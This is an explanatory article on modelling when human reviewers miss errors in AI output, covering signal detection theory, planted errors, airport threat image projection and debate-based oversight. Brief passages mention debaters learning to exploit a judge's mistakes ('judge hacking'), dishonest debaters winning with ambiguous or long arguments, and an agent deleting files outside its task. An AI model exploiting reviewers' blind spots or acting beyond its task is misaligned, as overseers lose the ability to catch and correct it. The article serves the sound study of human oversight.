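# Predicting when human reviewers will miss AI errors, using computational models of attention, memory and decision-making

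## The reviewing task and what a model of the reviewer should forecast

Organisations that use AI systems often ask a person to check the output before anyone relies on it. A programmer reads code that an AI agent wrote. A radiologist checks the regions a program marked on a scan. A paid rater compares a chatbot's answers, and the developer trains the next version on the ratings. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A reviewer is the person who accepts, rejects or passes on an AI system's output. Reviewers miss errors in patterned ways, so some psychologists and AI safety researchers want computational models that forecast the misses.

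In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants had read in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. They failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 tasks with such a defect, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. When a defect made the checks fail visibly, participants readily found it.

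### A stream of outputs and three possible actions

In the simplest form of the task, a reviewer checks a stream of outputs, each either faulty or sound. The reviewer accepts each output, rejects it, or escalates it to someone with more time or expertise. Rejecting and escalating both count as flagging. A miss is a faulty output that the reviewer accepts, and a false alarm is a sound output that the reviewer flags. The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags. Prevalence is the share of reviewed outputs that are faulty.

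In an invented example, two reviewers each check 200 AI-written code changes a day, of which four (2%) contain a serious defect. One reviewer approves everything, and the other flags 13 changes, of which three are faulty and ten are sound.

| Illustrative day of 200 changes | Approves everything | Flags 13 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes caught (of 4) | 0 | 3 |
| Sound changes flagged (of 196) | 0 | 10 |
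| Share of verdicts that are right | 98% | 94.5% |
| Catch rate | 0% | 75% |

When faults are rare, a reviewer who catches none of them can score higher on accuracy than one who catches some, because most of the score comes from sound outputs. A manager who sees only "98% correct" therefore can't tell whether anyone is reading the code.

The catch rate alone is also misleading, since a reviewer who rejects all 200 changes catches every defect. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI, makes the same point about exam design: a test that scores only the errors caught rewards suspicion, so the examiner should include true but surprising statements among the false ones and count how many true statements the candidate wrongly changes. A reviewer can also catch a defect by luck. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models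 as overseers, separately records "right-reason" hits, where the overseer rejects a faulty output and names the actual fault. It would be worth recording these hits for human reviewers as well.

All of these measures assume there is a fact about whether an output is faulty. There usually is for code with a written specification, but there may not be for an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a file or sending a message. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not and agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When competent people disagree that much about what counts as a fault, a "miss" may be just a difference of opinion, and a model of misses has no well-defined outcome to forecast.

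Research on automation also distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act on a problem because the automated system gave no warning, from errors of commission, in which a person acts on the system's wrong recommendation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that imperfect decision aids lead people, including experts, to make both kinds of error. A code reviewer who approves a defective change because the tests passed makes an error of omission. A reviewer who rejects a sound change because an AI checker wrongly marked it as dangerous makes an error of commission, in this case a false alarm. An error of commission can also be a miss, as when the agent's summary recommends approval and the reviewer follows it despite contrary evidence in the code. A model that represents only inattention will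 cover errors of omission but leave out much of the commission error.

### What the forecast should contain

An average catch rate is a poor forecast because catch rates can differ widely across tasks and reviewers. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the hidden defect 8% of the time in one task and 75% of the time in another. Self-described beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. How often participants already used AI agents made no detectable difference. A useful model therefore has to estimate, for a particular output, reviewer and moment, how likely the reviewer is to flag the output if it is faulty and how likely they are to flag it if it is sound.

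Approval records, which most teams already have, cannot supply these probabilities. Write p for prevalence, h for the catch rate and f for the share of sound outputs flagged. Then

approval rate = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f).

The record gives the left side of the equation, but the right side has three unknowns. In the running example (with illustrative numbers), the second reviewer approves 187 changes a day. If the catch rate falls from 75% to 25%, approvals rise to 189. They would also rise to 189 if the catch rate stayed the same and the reviewer raised two fewer false alarms a day.

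Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in real data in *Habituation at the Gate*. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on the software platform GitHub. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the latest, while written comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the more likely explanation, since reviewers who approved more also commented less. But they had no direct measure of the agents' code quality over those months. If the code improved, some or all of the change was reasonable.

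### What a cognitive model is

A cognitive model is a program or set of equations that predicts a person's choices from assumed mental processes, such as noticing, remembering and weighing evidence. The modeller gives it the same stream of outputs the reviewer saw, then compares the verdicts, or probabilities of verdicts, it returns with what the reviewer did.

Most discussions of reviewer error rely instead on a verbal list of biases. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated recommendation, and confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Both biases are real, but naming them doesn't produce a numerical forecast, and they can predict opposite errors in the same case. If a reviewer distrusts AI code, confirmation bias predicts that they will flag too much, while automation bias predicts that they will flag too little. Someone who knows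 the whole list still cannot work out how many of the four defects the reviewer will miss if the daily queue grows from 200 changes to 300.

A purely statistical predictor might forecast misses from the hour, the length of the change and the programming language. While conditions stay similar, it may well forecast better than any cognitive model, but it has difficulty when someone changes the work. Suppose a team plans to measure the catch rate by planting known errors among the changes under review, which would raise error prevalence from 2% to 6%. If prevalence never varied in the old data, the statistical predictor has no basis for predicting how the reviewer will respond. A cognitive model has a basis if it includes a mechanism through which prevalence affects the reviewer. This is an advantage only if the mechanism is roughly right. A model with a wrong mechanism will extrapolate just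 as readily, so the fair test is to compare the two predictors on new data.

*CoAX* (2026), a model of how people understand explanations of an AI system's decisions, uses such a mechanism. It stores past cases, retrieves those that are most recent and most similar to the present one, and combines their labels, giving closer matches more weight. If the same mechanism is applied to code review, a reviewer who has seen a hundred sound changes from the same agent remembers mostly cases that ended well. The model then predicts that the reviewer will approve a faulty change that resembles those cases and flag one that resembles a remembered failure. It therefore forecasts which defects the reviewer will miss as well as how many.

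Five families of model recur in this field. Signal detection theory treats a reviewer's ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones as separate from their readiness to flag an output. Models of attention and fatigue describe how detection changes over a working shift. Memory-based learning models, such as *CoAX*, derive a reviewer's trust in a system from remembered experience with it. Evidence accumulation models assume that a reviewer decides once enough evidence has built up for one verdict, so they forecast how long the reviewer looks as well as what they decide. Researchers can also train language models on records of human choices and use them to simulate people, which requires fewer assumptions about the mental processes behind those choices.

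### Scalable oversight and debate

In the cases so far, the reviewer could in principle find the fault by reading carefully. AI safety researchers also worry about work that a person could not judge unaided. Methods meant to make such judgement possible are called scalable oversight. *Confirmation bias* (2025) sets out a common framing, in which a weak but trusted judge oversees a powerful model that is not yet trusted, with help from other powerful models that may be no more trustworthy.

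Debate is the best-known of these methods. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a human judge reads the exchange and names a winner, and training rewards each system for winning. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow the argument about the passport, without having thought of the problem first. The hope is that when the debaters are well matched, the most convincing arguments will produce true and useful answers.

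Whether it does depends on the judge. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier that would extend a strong judge's reasoning but magnify a weak judge's biases. Their intuition is that a threshold of ability may separate the two cases. Debaters learn from the judge's verdicts, so they can learn to exploit the judge's regular mistakes. Researchers call this judge hacking.

Recent results with human judges are encouraging, but many errors remain to be explained. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after they read an AI debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so about two verdicts in five were still wrong after the debate. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve (51.25% before, 48.75% after).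 A choice between two answers also affects how errors are counted, because a judge who picks the false answer both accepts a faulty output and rejects a sound one.

### Three uses for a reviewer model

The simplest use of a reviewer model is forecasting. In the running example, with its illustrative numbers, if a team knew which ten of tomorrow's 200 changes the reviewer would be most likely to approve if they were faulty, it could send those ten to a second reader. A model can also help managers design review work by letting them test a shorter queue, more breaks or a different rate of planted errors on the simulated reviewer before trying it on staff. Researchers can also test oversight protocols by using the model as the judge in a debate and having debaters search for arguments that lead it to the wrong verdict, at a scale no panel of volunteers could handle.

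Forecasting requires accurate numbers for ordinary days, while a design decision only requires the model to rank the options correctly. Probing is by far the most demanding of these uses, because the debaters will push the model toward arguments unlike anything in the data it was built on, and a weakness found there matters only if people share it.

### Where the idea came from

The oldest research on this problem dates from the Second World War, when the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed faint echoes as a watch wore on. His work led to laboratory research on vigilance, the ability to keep looking for something rare. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, later found a related problem in automated plants and cockpits. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of automation" (1983) described how automating routine work turns the operator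 into a supervisor and takes away the practice a supervisor needs in order to step in. In a 2010 review of experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice does not overcome complacency about automation, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

In AI safety, Irving and Askell argued in 2019 that training AI systems on human judgements requires studying the people who make those judgements. They proposed experiments in which people play both the debaters and the judge, so that research could begin before AI systems were able to debate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has since turned their call to study humans into a research agenda.

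Two parts of AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda are relevant to reviewer models. The first, on systematic human error, considers raters who know less than the model they rate, and whose idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots may distort their verdicts. Its questions include whether developers should give confident raters more weight, whether giving raters more time to reflect is worth collecting fewer ratings, and whether people ignore an AI assistant's help or follow it slavishly. The second part calls for trials of scalable oversight protocols with human participants. In earlier trials, dishonest debaters won by using ambiguous language or by making long arguments whose flaw was hard to find.

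In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2025) report on a Dagstuhl seminar that brought together computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. They define oversight as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them to reduce risks sufficiently, and they say its effectiveness depends on epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. A code reviewer would therefore need to see what a change does, have the authority to block it, still be paying attention at the 180th change, and want to find defects more than to clear the queue. A cognitive model mainly addresses epistemic access and self-control, and it can't help if the company overrules the reviewer's rejections.

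One of the seminar's working groups called the human problems "old human factors wine in a new bottle". In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, the follow-up to the seminar, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) agree that some of the questions are old, but argue that the scale and opacity of current systems, and agents that act over many steps, also raise new ones. They say error detection depends on how detectable the error is, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work. Forecasting when reviewers will miss errors requires accounting for at least the first two.

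### How far the field has got

As of December 2026, no published model appears both to cover the whole process of reviewing AI output, from the stream of work to the reviewer's verdicts, and to have had its forecasts tested on new data from people. Among the partial models, *CoAX* covers people reading AI explanations. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models a reviewer who tires as an agent's safety filter escalates more actions, and finds that safety peaks below full escalation. For debate, *Can we trust the judge*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes applying signal detection theory to a judge's verdict on each claim in an argument, but it reports no experiment.

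The shortage of data partly explains this. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual argument or controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks, and little of it observes reviewers at their jobs. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, call the cognitive and social properties of human supervision "strikingly under-examined" and count limited attention and biased judgement among its main bottlenecks. Researchers who model reviewers therefore take much of their evidence from radar watching, baggage screening and aviation. Radar watchers and baggage screeners look for a shape on a screen, whereas a reviewer may be able to find the defect in an AI-written program only by working out what the code will do.

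## Measuring what reviewers miss

To fit or test a model of a reviewer, a team needs the reviewer's verdicts on outputs whose errors it already knows. Approval logs don't show which errors the outputs contained, so teams usually insert known errors into the review stream. But a team can choose sensible errors only once it understands what it takes to find them.

### What it takes to find an error

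*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* treats baggage screening as visual search followed by a decision, but reviewers of AI-written code often have to produce the evidence themselves. Dissanayake and colleagues included a billing task in which the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have exposed the defect. Testing an approved charge with an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should be zero.

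For each kind of error, a task analysis lists what the reviewer has on the screen, what would reveal the fault, how long it takes to check, and what the reviewer gains or loses by checking. Part of the analysis for the reviewer of 200 changes a day might look like this, with invented times.

| Defect | What would reveal it | On the screen? | Time needed (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code ignores refunds | A test with an equal charge and refund, or a close reading of the calculation | The calculation, but not the test | 4 minutes |
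| Code omits a requirement | A point-by-point comparison with the specification | The code, but not the specification | 10 minutes |
| Agent deleted a file outside the task | The agent's action log | Only if the reviewer opens the log | 2 minutes |
| Code misuses an unfamiliar library | The library's documentation | No | 20 minutes |

A reviewer who checks 200 changes in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. Even an alert reviewer can't make a ten-minute comparison for every change at that rate. A model that attributes every miss to inattention will therefore overestimate how many misses a rest break would prevent.

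Some evidence of an error may appear only in the agent's log. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read the full logs of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Nobody tested whether people reading the same logs would have done better, but an organization using human reviewers should at least record whether they could see the log and whether they opened it.

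Rewards affect whether reviewers make slow checks. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a survey in which 230 US bank professionals named the greatest human risk to their AI safety arrangements. Automation bias came first with 34%, and misaligned incentives second with 27%. The survey measures only opinion, but it is plausible that incentives matter. If a company rewards people for the number of reviews they finish, each ten-minute comparison reduces the reviewer's reward and benefits somebody else. Experiments may give participants too little reason to check. One of Dissanayake's participants admitted to checking less because the tasks felt low-stakes.

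### How developers check agents' work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. Much of their oversight came before the agent wrote any code. They restricted what it could touch, drafted a plan with it and split the job into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent work, and relied on a review afterwards to catch mistakes.

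They used four shortcuts in that review. They assumed that the agent had followed the agreed plan, and that the code was correct if it passed the tests. They skimmed files and summaries for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent on subjects they did not know. One of them had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Each shortcut suggests a kind of error worth planting, such as code that departs from the plan or a fault that the tests do not cover.

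How carefully developers reviewed code also varied with the job. One developer read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. A catch rate measured on prototypes would poorly predict the catch rate on code for a larger system. The interviews did not measure catch rates, and they rely on developers' accounts of their own habits.

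### Where checking failed in a controlled study

The experiment with 36 programmers provides more direct evidence. Dissanayake and colleagues logged what each participant did between receiving the agent's code and handing it over, so they could identify when each of the 43 failures on hidden defects occurred.

| How far the participant got | Failures (of 43) |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
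| Made extra checks, but only generic ones | 23 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, participants never tested a risk specific to the task. They typically reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In five others, participants had the revealing result but did not recognize what it meant. If reviewers only had to flag faulty changes, the last four would count as catches, leaving 39 misses.

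In the first round, participants were almost as confident when they had not fixed the hidden defect (4.12 out of 5) as when they had (4.30). Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at 4.14 for caught defects and 3.49 for missed ones. The sixteen people who caught one defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. These ratings are useful mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others.

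Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. The longer figure presumably includes the repair, so time to the first flag would be a cleaner measure. Eye-tracking glasses added little information. Across the whole group, eye movements differed between caught and missed defects, but most of the differences disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared tasks done by the same person. These measures were averaged over whole tasks, so gaze may still help answer a narrower question, such as whether the reviewer ever looked at the faulty line.

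### Planting known errors

Mistakes that AI models have really made are good errors to plant when testing reviewers. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 programmers on assertions that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had written for short Python functions. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. The researchers chose 26 functions for which the models had produced both a correct assertion and a logically wrong one, and excluded trivial cases. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the wrong ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

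A team can build a similar bank from its own past reviews and from defects found after release. Past reviews alone would supply only the errors that reviewers caught, leaving out the ones they tend to miss. A bank also becomes outdated as models change. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 are several generations old, and current models probably make different mistakes.

When testing what reviewers miss, researchers need a matched sound item for each faulty one. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a code-completion tool that sometimes suggested a deliberately wrong line, such as one that counted down where the student needed to count up. Among 55 students, those who accepted more suggestions with the tab key also accepted far more of the wrong ones (a rank correlation of 0.73). This may reflect careless reading, or it may arise because anyone who accepts nearly everything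 will accept the wrong lines too. Only a comparison with matched sound items can separate the two explanations.

Planted changes should arrive through the ordinary review queue at unpredictable times, with the same formatting and the same kinds of test results and agent summaries as real work. If they differ in any regular way, reviewers will learn to recognise the plants instead of the faults. The team also needs a reliable way to keep accepted plants from reaching users.

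The students did not know about the wrong lines in advance, a deception that the university's ethics board had approved. Airport screeners know that their employer plants threats, but not in which bags. Telling people that some items are planted, but not which ones, seems easier to defend in a workplace, particularly if the scores affect their jobs.

For each item, the log should record the verdict, the reason for any flag, the time taken and what the reviewer opened. It should also record how long the reviewer had been working, because in a study described by CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, screeners' catch rate fell after ten minutes when workload was high. A consultant in American Banker suggests asking reviewers how confident they are before and after they verify an item. Asking 200 times a day would slow the reviewer, so it may be necessary to ask about only a random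 sample of items.

### Threat images in airport baggage

Airports have used planted errors on a large scale for two decades. Threat image projection inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1–4% of bags. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without it, because the bag could also contain a real threat.

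Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. When a screener's catch rate on projections was one standard deviation higher, the odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher. But screeners caught 79% of the covert items, a lower rate than on projections. The projection scores therefore helped tell stronger screeners from weaker ones, but overstated how many real threats screeners would catch.

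Distinguishing between individual reviewers by their scores takes a lot of data. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. Buser and colleagues estimated it by splitting each screener's results into two halves and correlating them. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals need at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took 357 projections per screener in the first half-year and 728 in the last, because average scores had risen towards the maximum, leaving little difference between screeners to measure.

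Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) had found the same problem in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. With an easy set of images, the correlation between screeners' scores on odd and even days was only 0.33 after seven months. With a harder set, used for checked baggage, it reached 0.70 within one month, though that system also used complete prepared images of bags, which made difficulty more consistent. Half of those prepared bags were harmless, so the researchers could also measure false alarms.

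### How many errors a team needs

To estimate one reviewer's catch rate, a team can calculate the precision directly. Suppose, as an illustration, that the code reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors. The estimate is 80%, and the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p̂ is 0.8, n is 50 and z is 1.96. The result is 0.779 ± 0.109, or about 67% to 89%. Narrowing it to five points either side would take about 250 errors. Comparisons need more still: if the true catch rate is 80% in the morning and 70% in the afternoon, the team needs about 290 errors in each period for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

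Natural errors could give the same precision, but someone would first have to find them by checking every change more thoroughly than the reviewer did. At 2% prevalence, 50 natural errors would be spread across 2,500 changes, which is twelve and a half days of the reviewer's work. Checking those changes again at an illustrative 15 minutes each would take 625 hours, or nearly 16 working weeks. If the team plants eight errors a day, it has 50 verdicts on known errors in just over six days.

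Auditing a sample of approved changes takes less work but finds few misses. In the same illustration, a reviewer who sees four natural errors a day and catches 80% of them misses an average of 0.8 a day, among roughly 187 approvals. A colleague who rechecked 50 of those approvals a day would find about one miss a week.

The interval also assumes that the planted errors are independent examples of the errors the team cares about. Ten versions of each of five defects provide less information than 50 separate defects. Catch rates differed so widely between the defects in Dissanayake's experiment that the choice of defects can easily affect the estimate more than sampling error does.

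### When planting changes the reviewer

Planting eight errors a day would raise the share of faulty changes the code reviewer sees from 2% to about 6%. People tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones, so the reviewer may catch a larger share of errors during the measurement than before or after it. Airports use threat image projection partly for this effect, since it makes threats less rare. The effect is also acceptable for a team that plants errors permanently, because its reviewers will keep working under the conditions it measured. A team that intends to stop should plant fewer errors a day over a longer period (at one a day, reaching 50 would take ten working weeks), or try several planting rates and estimate how the catch rate changes with them.

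Feedback also changes behaviour. Dissanayake's participants saw their results after the first round, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4% in the second. Practice may explain part of the rise, but one participant said the results had made them suspect "there might be a trap in the questions".

Even a single obvious failure may briefly make reviewers more likely to catch the next defect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without defects came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the difference may not replicate. It is still a reason to space planted errors widely and to analyse the few verdicts after each one separately. Withholding results until the measurement ends would avoid much of the problem, but the team would lose the motivation and practice that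 airports hope to get from immediate feedback.

### When planted errors are too easy

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible artefact or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images where the threat appeared among loose items in a tray, but only 8% where it appeared in a bag. For code, the equivalent might be to put the fault in a full-sized change rather than a short snippet. Before using the planted changes, the team can ask experienced programmers outside the study to tell them apart from real ones. If the programmers do better than chance, the planted changes need to be made more realistic.

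When average catch rates approach 90%, Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the projections that screeners nearly always detect. This makes it easier to distinguish strong screeners from weak ones, but the average catch rate then describes performance on hard threats only. A team that wants to forecast misses needs planted errors as varied in difficulty as real ones, including easy ones.

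In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own flaws by their miss rate on independently planted flaws. This ratio can help with calibration. If a reviewer misses 40% of the AI's own flaws and 20% of the planted ones (illustrative figures), the ratio is 2, and a forecast based on the planted flaws would predict only half of the real misses. Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each type of flaw, since a reviewer may share the AI's blind spots on one type but not another.

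Ghanem interprets a ratio above 1 as correlated failure, in which the reviewer tends to overlook the same things as the AI, perhaps after reading its explanation. Planted errors that were too easy to find would also produce a ratio above 1. To check for this, the team could give both sets of errors to programmers who have not seen the agent's explanations. If these programmers also find the planted errors easier, the team should replace those errors before blaming the explanations.

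## Separating a reviewer's ability from readiness to flag

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of planted errors in March and 60% in April. The reviewer may have become worse at telling faulty changes from sound ones, or more reluctant to flag changes. A loss of skill might call for training or better tools, and reluctance for different instructions or incentives. A manager can't tell which has happened from the catch rate alone, but usually can from the catch rate and the false alarm rate together. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1950s, converts these two rates into a measure of ability, d′ ("d-prime"), and a measure of readiness to flag, the criterion c.

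### Two overlapping distributions of suspicion

The theory assumes that every output arouses some suspicion. Faulty outputs arouse more on average, but suspicion varies, so a clumsy but sound change may look worse than a faulty one with tidy code. The reviewer flags every output that arouses more than a certain level of suspicion, called the criterion, and misses the faulty outputs that don't.

In the standard version, suspicion follows one bell curve (a normal distribution) for sound outputs and another for faulty outputs, and both curves have the same spread. Take one standard deviation as the unit and measure suspicion from the midpoint between the two peaks. The peak for sound outputs lies at −d′/2 and the peak for faulty outputs at +d′/2, so d′ is the distance between them. A reviewer with criterion c has

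catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Let z be the inverse of Φ. Then z(catch rate) is d′/2 − c, and z(false alarm rate) is −d′/2 − c. The difference between them gives d′, and their sum gives −2c:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)].

A reviewer with a d′ of 0 flags faulty and sound outputs at the same rate. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards accepting outputs, and a negative c means the reviewer leans towards flagging them. In the running example, which uses illustrative numbers, the reviewer flagged three of four faulty changes and ten of 196 sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.3 and a c of about 0.5.

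Four defects are far too few for a reliable estimate. With so few, a reviewer may also catch all or none of them, which makes z infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends the usual remedy, adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. This works badly when there are many more sound items than faulty ones. The reviewer who approved all 200 changes gets a corrected catch rate of 10% and a corrected false alarm rate of 0.25%, which imply a d′ of 1.5 for someone who may have read nothing. With 50 planted errors and 50 matched sound changes, the same behaviour gives the correct d′ of 0.

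Even a balanced test of that size gives an imprecise estimate of d′. A reviewer who flags 40 of the 50 errors and 8 of the 50 sound changes has an estimated d′ of 1.8, with a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 2.4.

The assumption of equal spread may also be wrong for code. Some defects are much easier to see than others, so suspicion probably varies more among faulty changes than among sound ones. Suppose the peaks are two units apart, but the curve for faulty changes is 1.5 times as wide. If the reviewer raises the threshold from one unit above the peak for sound changes to three units above it, the calculated d′ rises from 1.7 to 2.3, although the reviewer's ability has not changed.

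A team can check the assumption by asking reviewers to rate their suspicion on a scale instead of answering yes or no. Each possible cut-off on the scale gives a catch rate and a false alarm rate, and these pairs trace a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If the spreads are equal, a plot of z(catch rate) against z(false alarm rate) is a straight line with a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means that suspicion varies more among faulty outputs. The team can then use d_a, which divides the distance between the peaks by an average of the two spreads, or the area under the ROC curve. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty output arouses more suspicion than a randomly chosen sound one, and it does not require bell curves. When the standard assumptions hold, a d′ of 2 corresponds to an area of 0.92.

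### Choosing a criterion

Suppose, as an illustration, that the reviewer of 200 changes a day has a d′ of 2. The results then depend on the criterion.

| Criterion c | Catch rate | Defects caught (of 4) | False alarms (of 196) | Share of verdicts that are right | Best choice if one miss costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 3.4 | 31 | 84% | 49 false alarms |
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 | 4 | 97% | 6.6 false alarms |
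| 1.95 | 17% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 98% | 1 false alarm |

To find the best criterion, consider an output that arouses suspicion x. If p is prevalence, flagging the output is worthwhile when

p × (cost of a miss) × φ(x − d′/2) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm) × φ(x + d′/2),

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The ratio of the two heights simplifies to e^(d′x), so the two sides are equal at

c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)].

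A reviewer who tries only to maximize accuracy treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. At 2% prevalence and a d′ of 2, the best criterion is ln(49)/2, or about 1.95, and the reviewer misses five defects in six. With a d′ of 1, the best criterion is 3.9, and the reviewer catches about one defect in 3,000. A company that rewards weak reviewers for accuracy when defects are this rare therefore encourages them to approve almost everything.

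When misses do much more harm than false alarms, the best criterion moves back down. Suppose a false alarm wastes 15 minutes of a programmer's time and a missed defect takes two eight-hour days to repair. A miss then takes up 64 times as much time as a false alarm, and for a d′ of 2 the best criterion is −0.13. The reviewer would catch 87% of defects and raise about 38 false alarms a day. Those false alarms would waste more than nine hours, about eight more than with a criterion of 1. A team might find that intolerable, but the lower criterion would also save nearly 24 hours of repairs a day.

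### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched displays for a target. When the researchers cut the share of displays with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

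Most of this effect comes from the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. At low prevalence, searchers' criteria were 1.80 standard deviations higher (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity, measured by d′, did not reliably change (0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Small studies tended to report larger criterion shifts, so the average may be too high, but it would have to be a gross overestimate for there to be no shift at all.

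The shift is in the direction that the formula for the best criterion gives when the goal is to be right as often as possible. Searchers may be adapting sensibly to that goal, even though it is the wrong one. If so, changing the rewards should change the effect, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewarding people for finding targets did reduce it.

The effect also appears outside the laboratory. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer. They missed a much lower percentage of the cancers than the hospital's expert readers had in ordinary work. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical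 Image Reading* found no increase in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

Feedback matters more for predicting what code reviewers will do. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, telling searchers after every display whether they had been right added about another standard deviation to the shift in criterion under low prevalence. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. In some experiments without feedback, low prevalence did not reliably shift the criterion. Caruso and colleagues therefore warn that laboratory studies may overstate the effect for jobs with little feedback. Code review is usually such a job, since a reviewer who approves a faulty change may not find out for months, if ever.

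Signal detection theory also predicts how planting errors affects the catch rate. If a team plants eight errors a day in the running example, 12 of 208 changes are faulty. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 who maximises accuracy would then lower their criterion from 1.95 to 1.40, and their catch rate would rise from 17% to 35%. Real reviewers may not follow the formula exactly.

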